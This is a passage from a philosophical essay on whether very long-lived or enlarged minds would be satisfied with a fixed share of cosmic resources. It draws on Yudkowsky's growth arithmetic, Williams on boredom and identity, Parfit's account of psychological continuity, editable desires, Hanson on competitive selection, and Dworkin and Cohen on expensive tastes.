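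Yudkowsky thinks that someone who could be happy with linear growth might last until the end of the universe, and have children who did the same. If the size of each mind and the number of minds both grow linearly, total demand grows as the square of time. A civilisation spreading near the speed of light gains volume as the cube of time, so it could meet that demand.

### What a larger share would be worth

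When demand grows exponentially, extra resources help surprisingly little. With the cube rule and a 2% demand, doubling a person's share adds 105 years to their life, whether they began with one star or a thousand galaxies. An equal share of about two and a half galaxies would last roughly 14,800 years, while all 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe would last one person about 18,200. Yudkowsky makes the same point about population, since cutting it to a tenth would give each person only another 350 years.

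If such a person cares only about how many years they live, their utility is close to logarithmic, so they would have little reason to fight over a second galaxy. Drexler's argument for sharing works well for them.

They might instead care about the total value of all their years. The last few centuries of an exponentially improving life contain nearly all its value, so under the cube rule the total rises roughly as the cube of their share of resources, and doubling the share gives eight times the value. Two neighbours with this preference and a galaxy each would gladly toss a coin for both galaxies, because an even chance of eight times the value is better than the certainty of what they have. Someone who valued resources linearly would be indifferent to that bet. People with this preference would be harder to bargain with than any collector of galaxies, even though they would have the same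 2% demand as the people who would happily share.

Distance would limit the growth before matter ran out. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so nobody starting near Earth could gather all of it in 15,000 years. The nearest large galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. A person who wanted every experienced year to be better than the last would have to think very slowly, or pause, while waiting for more matter to arrive, so the 15,000 years are best understood as subjective time.

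### Whether improvement has to be a percentage

The calculation is alarming only because it requires growth by a percentage. Yudkowsky gives three reasons to expect this requirement, but none is decisive.

People get used to good things. Yudkowsky suspects that lasting contentment may stay out of reach however long people pursue it, because evolution rarely favours an animal that is satisfied with what it has. If each improvement soon feels normal, people can keep feeling good only if their lives keep improving.

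An enhanced person could try to remove this habit of adaptation. Yudkowsky isn't sure that would work, because an event may be good partly by contrast with less good ones. He also worries that removing adaptation comes close to interfering with boredom, which he wants to keep because it stops people from ending up like Peer. One reader thought adaptation could be removed without removing boredom, since a bored person is tired of reading the same book every day, while a person who has adapted gets a new book every day and no longer feels any thrill.

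Yudkowsky partly agrees by the end of the post. Discussing evidence that people drift back to a largely inherited level of happiness, he says he would delete that tendency "without a qualm". It is hard to see how someone could delete it without also affecting adaptation to good events. The philosopher David Pearce would go much further and make boredom chemically impossible, according to Ziesche and Yampolskiy. In their example, a person altered this way could enjoy washing dishes without a break. That person would have no need to grow, but Yudkowsky would object to their life for the same reason he objects to Peer's.

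The second reason is based on Weber's law, the finding that people notice a change in a stimulus, such as a weight or a sound, only when the change exceeds a certain fraction of the original. A small addition to a very good life might go unnoticed, so improvements would have to keep getting larger in absolute terms.

Weber's law, however, concerns the size of a step, not how often people need one. If 2% is the smallest improvement a person can notice, there are about 14,700 noticeable steps between a human brain and a galaxy. At one step a year they would last 14,700 years, but at one step a century they would last almost 1.5 million. One reader said he would be satisfied with a life that went up and down at random, as long as the swings were big enough to keep him from getting bored. Another suggested lowering the level of pleasure too gradually to notice and then raising it suddenly, which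 would provide endless pleasant jumps without any growth.

The third reason is memory. Yudkowsky argues that larger brains would form larger memories and would need to grow exponentially to store them. This follows if the amount a mind stores each year is proportional to its size. A mind that stored a fixed amount each year would need to grow only linearly, however long it lived. Better compression would slow the growth in either case, but Yudkowsky doesn't expect it to stop the growth from being exponential.

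A mind that discarded old memories as fast as it made new ones could stay the same size. One reader of "Complex Novelty" proposed this, to have time for art and stories as well as learning. Forgetting also makes old pleasures new again. Ziesche and Yampolskiy give the example of enjoying a film whose plot the viewer no longer remembers, but they expect more sophisticated minds to have almost perfect memories and so to lose this benefit unless they choose to keep it. However, a person who forgets enough may repeat the same experiences without knowing it, much as in Vinge's tape loop, where the listener does know. Whether such a life is worse depends on whether growth is valuable in itself or only as a protection against boredom, which the memory argument doesn't show.

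Growth in value might not require more matter. The exchange that led to "Continuous Improvement" began when Robin Hanson pointed out that an investment earning 2% a year for 12,000 years would multiply about 10¹⁰⁰ times. Yudkowsky answered that there aren't that many atoms in the observable universe. Hanson replied that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom.

Yudkowsky tests the reply on pleasure. If pleasure needed a proportional mass of brain chemicals, a peak experience that improved by 10% a year would need enough of them to collapse into a black hole within 1,200 years. A mind that stored the intensity of its pleasure as a number in the standard 64-bit computer format, which goes up to about 10³⁰⁸, could keep up the same rate for almost 7,500 years. Each bit added to the exponent would double that time, so forty more bits would allow thousands of trillions of years.

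It is unclear whether storing a larger number in memory would produce more pleasure. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know what has to happen to a pattern of bits for anyone to experience anything. He also notes that the number format keeps only about 16 significant digits, so an ordinary human pleasure would soon be lost to rounding. If storing larger numbers did work, a person could meet a demand for steady percentage growth for eons with a tiny share of resources, though it would be strange to stake a whole future on this.

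The opposite objection is that space has less room than Yudkowsky assumes. A reader pointed out that, according to present physics, the information a sphere can hold increases with its surface area, not its volume, because anything denser would become a black hole. Total growth could then be at most proportional to the square of the radius, so the cubic growth Yudkowsky thought possible for an expanding civilisation would eventually fail. The objection is correct but has little effect on anybody's share. For a sphere as wide as the Milky Way, the limit is about 10¹¹¹ bits, while the galaxy's stars contain only about 10⁶⁸ atoms. A mind made of ordinary matter would run out of atoms long before it reached the information limit.

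### Enough for the person who exists now

Yudkowsky ends the post less sure that he wants what the calculation describes. He can't imagine a galaxy-sized version of himself. He wants to live one more day and expects to want the same tomorrow, and "living forever" is only what those wishes add up to. If he could achieve every goal he can now concretely picture, he asks, shouldn't that be enough? A self a hundred years older could see another century or so ahead, and so on through thousands of generations, until some distant, galaxy-sized being had no room left to grow.

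Yudkowsky still hopes that physics will allow more, but the remark suggests how someone with an open-ended desire could accept a fixed share. The goals they can picture at any one time would take a finite amount of resources. If we count the person as a new self each century, a share of two and a half galaxies would cover every goal that nearly 150 successive selves could think of, even at 2% growth a year. Only the last few would feel the limit, because a mind growing exponentially takes up half of its share in the final 105 years. Someone deciding today whether to accept such a share would have to ask how much they care about a being 10⁴² times their size, which would remember them, if at all, as a tiny part of its past.

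## The view that very long life exhausts desire or changes the person

In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), Bernard Williams argued that people who lived long enough would either run out of things worth living for or change so much that somebody else would enjoy the extra years. Both outcomes matter for dividing space. People who run out of desires will never need a whole galaxy. If they turn into somebody else, it is unclear who would own a galaxy that had been given to them.

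### The woman who was 42 for three centuries

The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman with the initials EM. The philosopher John Martin Fischer (1994) retells the story in *Why Immortality is Not so Bad*. EM's father gave her an elixir of life when she was 42. At the time of the play she is 342, still has the body of a 42-year-old, and has become bored and indifferent. She refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

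Williams argues that EM has lost her categorical desires. Many desires are conditional, meaning that a person has them only if they assume they will stay alive. Greene (2017), in *Value in Very Long Lives*, gives the example of dental treatment. People want it if they are going to live, but nobody goes on living to have it. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, doesn't depend on that assumption, so it can give a person a reason to live.

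Williams set two conditions for an endless life to be worth wanting. The person who lives it must be the same person who wants it now, and the life must have enough to do with that person's present reasons for wanting to survive. Someone who wants to live on to study birdsong would gain little from a future in which they had forgotten birds and loved chess instead.

Williams thought that having a character means having had a limited range of experiences and seeking out a limited range of new ones. If a person's character stays fixed, they will eventually have had every experience that suits it and will get bored. They may stay interested if their character keeps changing, but the change may leave nothing of the aims that once made survival attractive. Greene points out that this problem would arise in any life long enough to use up the experiences that suit a person's character, even a finite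 one.

We can't work out from Williams's argument how long a person would take to exhaust their desires. If a person's character allowed for a trillion different days worth living, living them all would take 2.7 billion years. Arbital loosely estimates that one star could support 10²⁵ human-equivalent lives, so 2.7 billion years of ordinary living would use about three billionths of a billionth of a star. If Williams is right about people with fixed characters and human-sized minds, almost any fixed share of resources would be more than they could use on themselves.

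Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, separate self-focused desires, such as wanting to eat a warm chocolate chip cookie, from desires that somebody else should enjoy one. Williams's argument that very long life exhausts desire is most convincing for the self-focused kind. A person who wanted nothing more for themselves could still have open-ended altruistic desires, so exhaustion would limit only what they demand for themselves.

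### Whether boredom has to come

Fischer replies to Williams that only some pleasures exhaust themselves. Someone who climbs a mountain only to prove that they can has no reason to climb it again. But good food, music and sex are repeatable, and people return to them throughout their lives. Against Professional Philosophy (2020), in a summary of Fischer's argument, explains that these pleasures need spacing out, since anyone would tire of the same meal three times a day. An endless life has room for those gaps, so Fischer sees no good reason to think that every pleasure must eventually wear out.

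The reply shows that Williams hasn't proved his case, but it may not address what EM lacks. She could presumably still enjoy a good dinner, but Williams wanted to know what would give her a reason to stay alive for the next one. Dinner may be like dental treatment, worth having only for someone who will be alive anyway. But some people seem to need no more than such ordinary pleasures as a reason to live. Greene doubts that a routine of walking at dawn, gardening for a couple of hours and drinking wine on the balcony at sunset would have to become boring.

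1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) suggests that the wish to understand the universe, to love other people, or to become a better person could be a categorical desire that never runs out. The wish to understand the universe is the weakest example, because nobody knows whether there are endless discoveries worth making. Love looks more durable, because a person can go on loving somebody without learning anything new.

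In *Immortality without boredom*, Bortolotti and Nagasawa (2009) conclude that Williams gives no persuasive argument that repetition must make people tired of living. They distinguish situational boredom, which is boredom with a particular thing, from habitual boredom, which extends to life in general. Hearing the same song too often causes situational boredom, but Williams's argument requires repetition to cause habitual boredom. Psychological evidence about boredom comes from people who live for decades, however, so it can't rule out that the two kinds merge after ten thousand years.

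The dispute is partly about how secure against boredom an endless life has to be. Burley (2009) recounts that Williams demanded that such a life contain something that would make boredom unthinkable, and that Fischer called this too strict because nobody demands it of an ordinary life. Fischer is surely right, since a life with some dull centuries could be well worth having.

Greene's reply, the most practical one, is that someone who grew bored after a thousand years could be treated much as doctors already treat anxiety and depression. Those treatments change the brain, but nobody thinks a patient who recovers has become a different person. To show that boredom is unavoidable, Williams would have to show that people must feel bored by repetition to remain themselves, which is very hard to believe.

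Greene adds that drugs may be unnecessary, because forgetting can keep old pleasures fresh. Williams seems to have assumed that people with endless lives would forget nothing. If memory fades as it does now, a life could repeat itself forever without seeming repetitive. Greene suggests keeping very similar stretches of life at least a few hundred years apart.

A mind with a limited repertoire of mental states must eventually repeat them, and Perry (2004) regards such an "Eternal Return" as neither real continuation nor immortality. The objection applies to infinite lives, but no finite share of resources would support one. A mind with only 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. If it changed state a trillion times a second for a trillion years, it would pass through about 3 × 10³¹ of them. Exact repetition therefore wouldn't be what ends a long life, but this doesn't prove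 that good experiences would last, because most of the possible states would be meaningless noise.

Greene also reports Samuel Scheffler's argument that endless time would make it impossible to value anything, since people value health, safety or creative work only because their time is limited. Greene answers with Niko Kolodny's observation that small children care intensely about their parents' attention and about learning new skills, although they barely understand that they will die. Scheffler's argument would also not apply to people with a fixed share of energy, because they would know that it could sustain them for only a finite number of years.

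None of these arguments can show what a given person would feel after a million years. Greene quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who couldn't imagine getting bored with life and wondered whether Williams was simply more easily bored. Given this uncertainty, Gorman concludes that some people with unusual psychological features may be able to enjoy an immortal life, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them.

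The bet looks less daunting if people who accept a share of space can still choose to die, as EM did, when they no longer want to live. If Gorman is right, most people will eventually leave part of their share unused, and a few will want to keep living for as long as their resources last.

If Fischer's or Greene's reply to Williams is right, even those few who need only a garden and a glass of wine can have an open-ended desire for more years. A person with that desire would still want more after 10²⁷ years, which by Arbital's estimate is how long a single star could keep them going if they could store the energy.

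### Boredom and interest in *Deep Utopia*

Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can do everything better than they can. It distinguishes the feeling of boredom from whether a person's life is objectively interesting, which doesn't depend on how they feel about it. Williams's use of the word "boredom" conflates the two.

Bostrom thinks that engineers could remove the feeling of boredom. But the Kirkus review of *Deep Utopia* quotes his warning that this would have an "ethical cost", because people's attitudes ideally should match reality. A person enthralled by something that stopped being interesting long ago would be making a kind of mistake. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Peer, the character in *Permutation City* who happily carves table legs.

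A shortage of interesting things would be harder to engineer away. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Bostrom is unsure whether someone who lived for a billion years would run out of art. AIs could make new works faster than anyone could look at them, but eventually there might be no new ones worth looking at. Bostrom suggests that people could then adjust their standards a little to appreciate finer and finer differences.

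That suggestion works only if the finer differences are worth noticing. A person who learns to taste more in wine notices qualities the wine already had. But someone who lowers their standards whenever art runs short recreates the mismatch between attitude and reality that made it wrong to delete boredom.

Bostrom also points out that life already becomes less interesting as people age. He tells the students in the book that his lectures will probably never interest them as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. Adults can understand far more than babies, which may make up for learning more slowly. Few adults think their lives stopped being worthwhile after early childhood, so a decline in novelty is not by itself a reason to stop living.

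Some of what makes life good may not depend on novelty. Bostrom writes that a person might exhaust Shakespeare after a few decades of study, but that their 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be worth as much as one they drank a century earlier. He imagines that even people who had stopped developing could live in something like a kaleidoscope, where the patterns keep changing under the same rules.

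People could also ration their discoveries. Bostrom told Johnathan Bi in *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025) that ignorance might become scarce in a very long life, and that people might save some of the great mysteries for later, like bottles of a rare champagne. Rationing would delay the end of discovery but would not add more things to discover.

Of these remedies, tea, rationing and finer standards need only more time, and a human-sized mind can enjoy them all. But the review also describes people who let engineers turn them into beings able to appreciate art as far beyond humanity as Shakespeare is beyond a tree frog. This remedy requires a larger mind and is close to fun theory's answer to boredom. A person who insists that every century be objectively interesting might have to keep enlarging their mind.

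In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) points out that Bostrom argues immense pleasure and beauty might make up for a loss of meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh them against meaning. The same problem arises when interest runs short. Without a way to compare a thousand years of enjoying tea with one deep discovery, nobody can calculate how large a mind a reasonable person would want.

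Bostrom doesn't expect everyone in a solved world to be satisfied. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *The path to utopia* (2024), he says that at least some people surely have "unlimited appetites", and gives the example of two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. Boredom with yachts might end this desire, unless they had removed their capacity for boredom.

### When the person changes

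Forgetting and growth both keep life fresh by changing the person, which raises the other half of Williams's dilemma. *Astral Codex Ten* imagines a jaded inhabitant of utopia who spends a century as Napoleon, with at most a vague memory of any earlier life. This would relieve the boredom, but Williams would ask why anyone should look forward to a life in which they had forgotten everything they now care about.

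*Practical Identity*, a paper on the afterlife, accepts that people "as we are now" would not survive for ever if they changed enough to avoid boredom. It takes a less gloomy view of this than Williams did, because whoever does survive may have a good and meaningful life, even though people today would be wrong to look forward to that life as their own.

Jernberg, who presents a podcast on the philosophy of death, thinks Williams required a good future to resemble the present too closely, which would count against changes that people would be glad of. This objection is fair for changes within an ordinary life, since a teenager can have reason to look forward to middle age without sharing a 50-year-old's tastes. Showing that the same holds for a being the size of a galaxy would take further argument.

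In *The Future Is Not What It Used to Be*, Behrendt (2022) points out a second problem that Williams mentioned in his essay but didn't develop. A very old person may feel alienated by unwanted changes in the world around them. They could respond by changing with the world, which would make them less like their earlier self, or by staying as they are among people who share nothing with them. Someone who owned a few star systems could limit the problem by building a place where little changed.

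Bostrom (2013) argues in *Why I want to be a posthuman when I grow up* that it could be very good for people to become posthuman, meaning they would greatly exceed present limits on health, thought or emotion. He considers three reasons for doubt: the person might not survive the change, might have to abandon particular people and projects, or might lose a way of life. Only the first is strictly about identity. Even a person who certainly survived could still fail Williams's test if they kept nothing they once lived for.

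### A mind that grows for 14,700 years

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a way to describe gradual change. Two selves are psychologically connected if there are direct links between them, such as when the later one remembers what the earlier one did, carries out its intentions or keeps its beliefs. Connectedness comes in degrees, and it is strong if there are at least half as many direct links as there normally are from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. A 90-year-old who remembers nothing of being five is still continuous with the child, because each day's self was strongly connected to the next.

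Parfit thought that psychological connectedness and continuity matter more than whether two selves are strictly the same person. He argued that people could rationally care less about their distant future if they would be less connected to the self who lived it. Jeff McMahan developed a related idea in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He holds that a person's present interest in a future good depends on how good it would be and on how strongly their mind now is connected to the mind that would enjoy it. A weak connection reduces the interest even if the person will certainly exist then.

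Suppose a woman enlarges her mind tenfold every 349 years, the rate in Yudkowsky's calculation, until it is the size of a galaxy. Suppose she also loses 0.1% of her remaining original memories, aims and traits each year. The 0.1% is invented, but any steady rate of loss gives the same pattern.

| Years | Size of her mind | Original contents she still has | Fraction of her mind that is original |
|---|---|---|---|
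| 100 | 1.9 times | 90% | 47% |
| 349 | 10 times | 71% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 740 times | 37% | 0.05% |
| 5,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ times | 0.7% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 14,700 | 10⁴² times | 0.00004% | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |

Each day she keeps more than 99.999% of what is left of her original self, and her newer memories also link one day to the next. These links form an unbroken chain, so on a view like Parfit's the galaxy-sized mind is continuous with the woman. But after about 690 years, when half of the original contents have gone, she is no longer strongly connected to her starting self.

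The last two columns of the table show that after 349 years she still has most of what she began with, but it makes up only 7% of her mind. The amount she keeps seems the better measure of whether her present self has reason to care about her future. What adults knew at five is a small share of what they know now, but few people think this alone gave the child less reason to care about growing up.

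McMahan's idea can turn an open-ended desire into a satiable one. Suppose the woman's concern for any future year is proportional to the original contents she will still have then, and that every year is equally good. The first year counts fully, the next counts 0.999 as much, and so on:

1 + 0.999 + 0.999² + … = 1,000

She now values an endless life only as much as 1,000 years that she cared about fully. Resources that lasted 4,600 years would give her 99% of that value. Greene describes a more extreme case, in which someone who ignored everything more than 1,000 years ahead would make decisions much like a person with 1,000 years to live.

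The result changes if life keeps improving. If each year is 2% better than the one before, then even with the 0.1% loss of connection, each year counts about 1.9% more than the last, and the total grows without limit. The total would be limited only if she lost more than about 2% of her remaining original self each year, or half of it every 35 years.

This calculation assumes that she cares about the later mind's happiness whatever it enjoys, and Williams would object to that assumption. If the galaxy-sized mind enjoys things unconnected to her present aims, she may not want to count its growing happiness as a growing benefit to herself. Her stake in the later years could then fall even as they improved, and she could reasonably accept a share that would be too small for the mind she would become.

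### Who holds the claim after a million years

After a million years at the same rate of loss, nothing of the woman's original mind would remain. Even at a hundredth of that rate, only about 0.005% would remain. If everyone changed like this, the people who first divided the galaxies would all be gone, although nobody had died.

Whether people's shares of space should still belong to the minds that develop from those people depends partly on whether continuity is enough for survival. Greene thinks it can be, and relies on it to defend fading memory, since the earliest self would still be indirectly linked to the latest. But Greene also describes David Lewis's treatment of Methuselah, the biblical figure who lived for centuries. Lewis thought that if survival requires direct links, what looks like one very long life may contain many people whose lives overlap. On this view, a share of space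 would pass gradually from one person to another, without any moment of inheritance.

A rule based on direct links would be difficult to live under. People would have to prove how much of their old self remained, and their neighbours could gain by arguing that they had become someone else and should give up their galaxy. Anyone who wanted to keep their property would have a reason to avoid learning or growing. Under ordinary property law, an 80-year-old still owns the house they bought at 30, however much they have changed. There are good practical reasons to let a share follow the chain of continuity, even if the later holder is, by Lewis's standard, somebody else.

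The chain would also split if the woman copied her mind, since both copies would be continuous with her. If each copy received a full share, people could multiply their holdings by copying themselves, so the original share would have to cover both.

Continuity would determine who holds the share, but not whether the holder must keep the agreement that came with it. Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he begs her to in middle age. He tells her that if he lost his ideals, the older man would not be him.

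When the older man asks to be released, his wife may reasonably feel that she can't agree, because she made her promise to somebody who no longer exists. People who accept a fixed share now would be in the young nobleman's position, making a bargain to restrain later selves who might want far more and might protest that they never agreed to it.

The later mind's protest that it never agreed to a limit of one galaxy is weaker than it sounds. If it is the same person as the earlier mind, it did agree. If it is a new person, it received its galaxy from a predecessor who had no right to more, so it would need some other ground for claiming a larger share, such as what it now needs or how much good it could do with the resources.

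## The view that people will choose how much they want

The first three views treat the growth or decline of desire as something that happens to people, but minds that run on computers may be able to choose what they want. *Cosmic NIMBYs and the Repugnant Conclusion*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that digital people with access to their own code could change their desires to match the ones they wish they had. Today, a smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes can do little to remove the craving directly. If she could easily delete it, keeping it would be a choice, and so would keeping a desire for whole galaxies.

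On this view, people will choose their own k, the amount of resources that half satisfies them, so studying human psychology alone can't show whether desires will stay satiable. The answer depends on what people choose, what the rules allow them to choose, and which of them end up with most of the resources.

### Reasons to choose modest wants

*Cosmic NIMBYs* expects people to avoid tastes that are hard to satisfy, because these would leave them dissatisfied. They might prefer abstract mathematics, or writing poetry with digital friends, which need little energy or matter. They would presumably also drop desires that only one person can satisfy at a time, such as the desire for a fancier car than the neighbour's.

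In *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2006) explains that people have an incentive to develop inexpensive tastes, which by definition give more satisfaction for the same resources. Choosing an expensive taste seems irrational on its face. An equal share of space would almost completely satisfy a person who kept their desires at the scale of one star, but not one who raised them to the scale of a thousand galaxies.

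This reasoning implies that people would choose whichever wants are easiest to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe a mind whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist. Anyone who adopted that preference would have everything they wanted without effort, but hardly anyone would adopt it, because people care about the things they want as well as about getting what they want. A mother, for example, wouldn't think she was looking after her children if she made herself stop caring about them.

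People who edit their wants judge each change by the wants they already have. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most goal-directed agents will protect their goals for this reason. In his example, an arsonist alters an agent that loves books so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent would be content, but the original agent wants the books to survive, so it has a reason to resist the change.

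This view is reassuring for people with modest desires. Someone who wants friends, a house by the sea and a few thousand years to enjoy them gains nothing, judged by those desires, from coming to want a thousand galaxies.

But the same reasoning is also a reason to keep open-ended wants. The person described earlier, with a trace of linear desire that only a vast fortune brings out, would be easy to satisfy if they deleted the trace. But once they owned an equal share of space, they could lose nearly a fifth of the value of their life by their present standards. People who can edit their wants would tend to keep the ones they have when they get the tools, and to strengthen the ones they are proud of. Those probably include curiosity, since few people wish they were less curious.

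### Choosing wants that nobody can yet imagine

A person might enhance her mind to understand physics or music better, and acquire new desires as a side effect. She can't compare her life with and without the enhancement beforehand, because she would need the enhanced mind to know what she would enjoy.

The philosopher L. A. Paul examines choices of this kind in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people what they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Paul's examples include having a child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. Under decision theory, people should weigh how good each outcome would be for them, but no human can estimate how good life as a vampire would be. Even if every vampire reported loving it, those reports would reflect tastes that humans do not share.

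Paul answers that people can choose such an experience to discover what the new life is like and what they would come to prefer, whether or not they enjoy it. This makes it rational for a curious person to enlarge her mind, and equally rational for someone else to decide that they would rather not know. But a person who chooses on this basis accepts new wants without knowing what she will have to give up for them.

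In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard doubts that people usually acquire new values all at once. Her example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music, which she can't yet enjoy. If she already loved it, she wouldn't need the class, and if she only wanted an easy grade, she wouldn't be trying to love it. Callard calls the student's reason "proleptic", meaning that it depends partly on something she already cares about, such as the grade, and partly on a value she barely understands and hopes to understand better.

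Callard's account suits a mind that grows by 0.66% a year, the rate in Yudkowsky's calculation, better than one that becomes enormous overnight. At each stage the person can judge whether her new interests are worth having, and stop if they aren't. The account wouldn't justify installing a taste directly, as software did when it gave Peer his passion for table legs. If Callard is right, people can rationally come to want far more than they can now imagine, but they do it by learning to see the value of new things, which takes time and can fail.

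Gradual growth also carries a risk, because the earlier stages shape the tastes a person uses to judge each new one. A series of small choices, each reasonable when she made it, could leave her with an appetite she would have refused at the start.

### What competition selects for

Robin Hanson argues that even if nearly everyone chooses modest wants, they will lose influence to people who want more. In *On Evolved Values*, he grants that people may be content to pursue their present values with their present resources, but warns that "tendencies like yours will become a declining fraction of future behavior". *Cosmic NIMBYs* makes a similar point about any small group with a higher birth rate or a stronger taste for expansion. If such a group began with a thousandth of all resources, and its holdings grew 1% a year faster than everyone else's, it would own half of all resources after about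 700 years.

Long lives make small disadvantages matter more. In *Long Views Are Competitive*, Hanson separates what people want from what they have to accommodate. Someone who plans only for the next 24 hours can ignore work, food and even water, but someone who plans for a decade can't ignore any of them. Similarly, a firm whose costs are slightly higher than its rivals' will probably survive the next year, but it is less likely to stay profitable for decades. The same applies to people who expect to live for eons. If a taste for leisure slowed the growth of someone's holdings by only 0.01 percentage points a year, those holdings would halve relative to a rival's every 6,900 years for as long as growth continued.

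Hanson predicts in *Long Views Are Coming* that competition will eventually put actors with very long plans in charge. He welcomes this because someone would finally be looking after the distant future. These actors might be organisations rather than people. He raises the possibility of investment funds that reinvest everything and whose survival depends on how well they grow, though he admits some unease about powerful organisations that don't share human preferences. If a person with simple tastes handed a galaxy to such a fund, the fund would act as though its owner were insatiable.

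Which kind of open-ended desire wins this competition matters to anyone who hopes to bargain. Hanson's *Evolved Preferences* summarises a model by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley in which selection favours investors who are as patient as possible and whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. In *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*, Hanson (2003) similarly predicts from a later Blume and Easley paper that our descendants will value future consumption as much as present consumption.

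A repeated bet shows why selection might favour logarithmic utility. Suppose people can stake any part of their wealth on a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and otherwise loses it. A person with linear utility stakes everything each time to maximise their expected wealth. After 45 rounds, the chance that they have anything left is about one in ten billion. A person with logarithmic utility stakes a fifth of their wealth each time, and their wealth typically grows by about 2% per round.

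This kind of selection would make a compromise easier to reach, since Drexler's argument for sharing works much better on people with logarithmic utility than on people with linear utility. But selection takes many rounds to remove the reckless gamblers, and an early division of space would happen before most of those rounds.

How far selection goes also depends on politics. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If they don't coordinate, competition decides who prevails. If they can reliably protect one another's property, a person with modest desires can keep a galaxy however fast the neighbours expand elsewhere. That person would be rich and live in a mild environment, and Hanson thinks people in those conditions can concentrate on what they want.

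### Wants that somebody else chooses

A government that could edit its citizens' desires could make them content with any share of resources. It could promise everyone a galaxy, give each person a planet, and then edit them to be happy with it. *Cosmic NIMBYs* raises the related worry that an authoritarian regime might force its digital subjects to want the regime to continue.

Shulman and Bostrom consider a milder case, in which people design new digital minds to support the property and privileges of existing humans. They compare this with genetically engineering a child's inclinations, which many people would find objectionable even if the child later approved. But they see two differences. Unlike parents, who can leave their child's genes alone, a programmer has to give a new mind some preferences. Careful design might also spare a digital mind the conflict that a child could have between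 engineered inclinations and deeper ones.

Neither difference would excuse editing someone who already exists, because the edit would override wants that person already has. If a population became content only after its rulers edited its wants, its contentment would be no evidence that its share had been large enough.

### Louis and the plovers' eggs

Suppose a woman has freely enlarged her mind, and her galaxy no longer satisfies her. Does she have a claim to another, leaving aside whether she is still the person who received the first?

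The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a similar case on a smaller scale. He asked whether justice should make people equal in welfare (how well their lives go) or in resources. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) describes Dworkin's character Louis, who has trained himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. If justice required equal welfare, everyone else would have to pay for the claret. Dworkin rejected this and concluded that justice should equalise resources, so Louis would get the same as other people and could spend it on claret if he liked.

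In a passage Kaplow quotes, Dworkin stresses that Louis is neither careless nor perverse, and is trying to make his life better. Dworkin's objection doesn't depend on Louis having bad motives, so the enlarged woman can't avoid the comparison by saying that her new interests are nobler than eggs.

In *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin (1981) imagines that Jack and Jill have equal resources and enjoy their lives about equally. Jack believes that with unlimited resources he could explain the origin of the universe, so he thinks his present life is only a small fraction as good as it could be. Jill has no comparable dream. Dworkin sees no reason to take anything from Jill, because their lives are going about equally well and they differ only in their beliefs about what a life could be.

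Dworkin adds that people can reasonably regret having less than a normal lifespan, normal powers or a fair share of resources, but not lacking supernatural powers or the lifespan of Methuselah. Cognitive enhancement would change what counts as normal. If most people had minds a thousand times larger than ours, someone with a present-day brain could reasonably regret that. Someone who wished to be the size of a galaxy still could not reasonably regret being smaller, unless that size had become normal too.

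The philosopher G. A. Cohen agrees that Louis should get nothing extra, but thinks Dworkin gives the wrong reason. Cohen imagines one man who loves fishing, which is cheap, and another who loves photography, which he can't afford. The photographer hates fishing and could not have helped it, so his life is much less pleasant. Cohen thinks society should subsidise his hobby. Dworkin would refuse, since the two men have equal resources. For Cohen, justice should distinguish "between responsibility and bad luck, not between preferences and resources".

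Cohen and Dworkin would both refuse another galaxy to a woman who enlarged her mind knowing how many resources it would need. They would probably disagree about a mind that somebody else had built large. Cohen could compare it to a kidney patient who needs dialysis, because it never chose its needs. The public would not necessarily have to meet those needs, however. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that where reproduction is very easy, prospective parents might have to post a bond that covers their offspring's needs before creating them.

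Dworkin's theory fits enlarged minds less well. According to a review of *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), he wants distribution to be "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive", so that people's shares reflect their choices and not their natural advantages. Choosing to enlarge one's mind reflects an ambition, but the larger mind then becomes an endowment. Compensating someone for that endowment would also be odd, because Dworkin compensates people whose powers are weak, and an enlarged mind has enormous powers that take a lot of resources to run.

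The case of Jude, another of Dworkin's characters, suggests that choosing to want more doesn't always disqualify someone from getting more. Jude begins with very modest desires. He then reads Hemingway and cultivates a wish to see bullfights, but even with the cost of travelling to Spain, he needs less than other people to be equally happy. Cohen would let him have the money for the trip, though he might give Jude a little less than the normal income. Many digital people could be in Jude's position. If running a digital person cost a tenth as much as supporting a biological one, a digital person could double their wants and still need only a fifth as much as a biological person.

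### When people can unlearn any taste

Cohen asks whether a person could have avoided a disadvantage and whether they could overcome it now. In his view, someone who could overcome it may ask others to help pay for doing so, but may not ask for compensation instead unless compensation is cheaper. He imagines offering a man with an expensive taste in music free therapy that would train him out of it.

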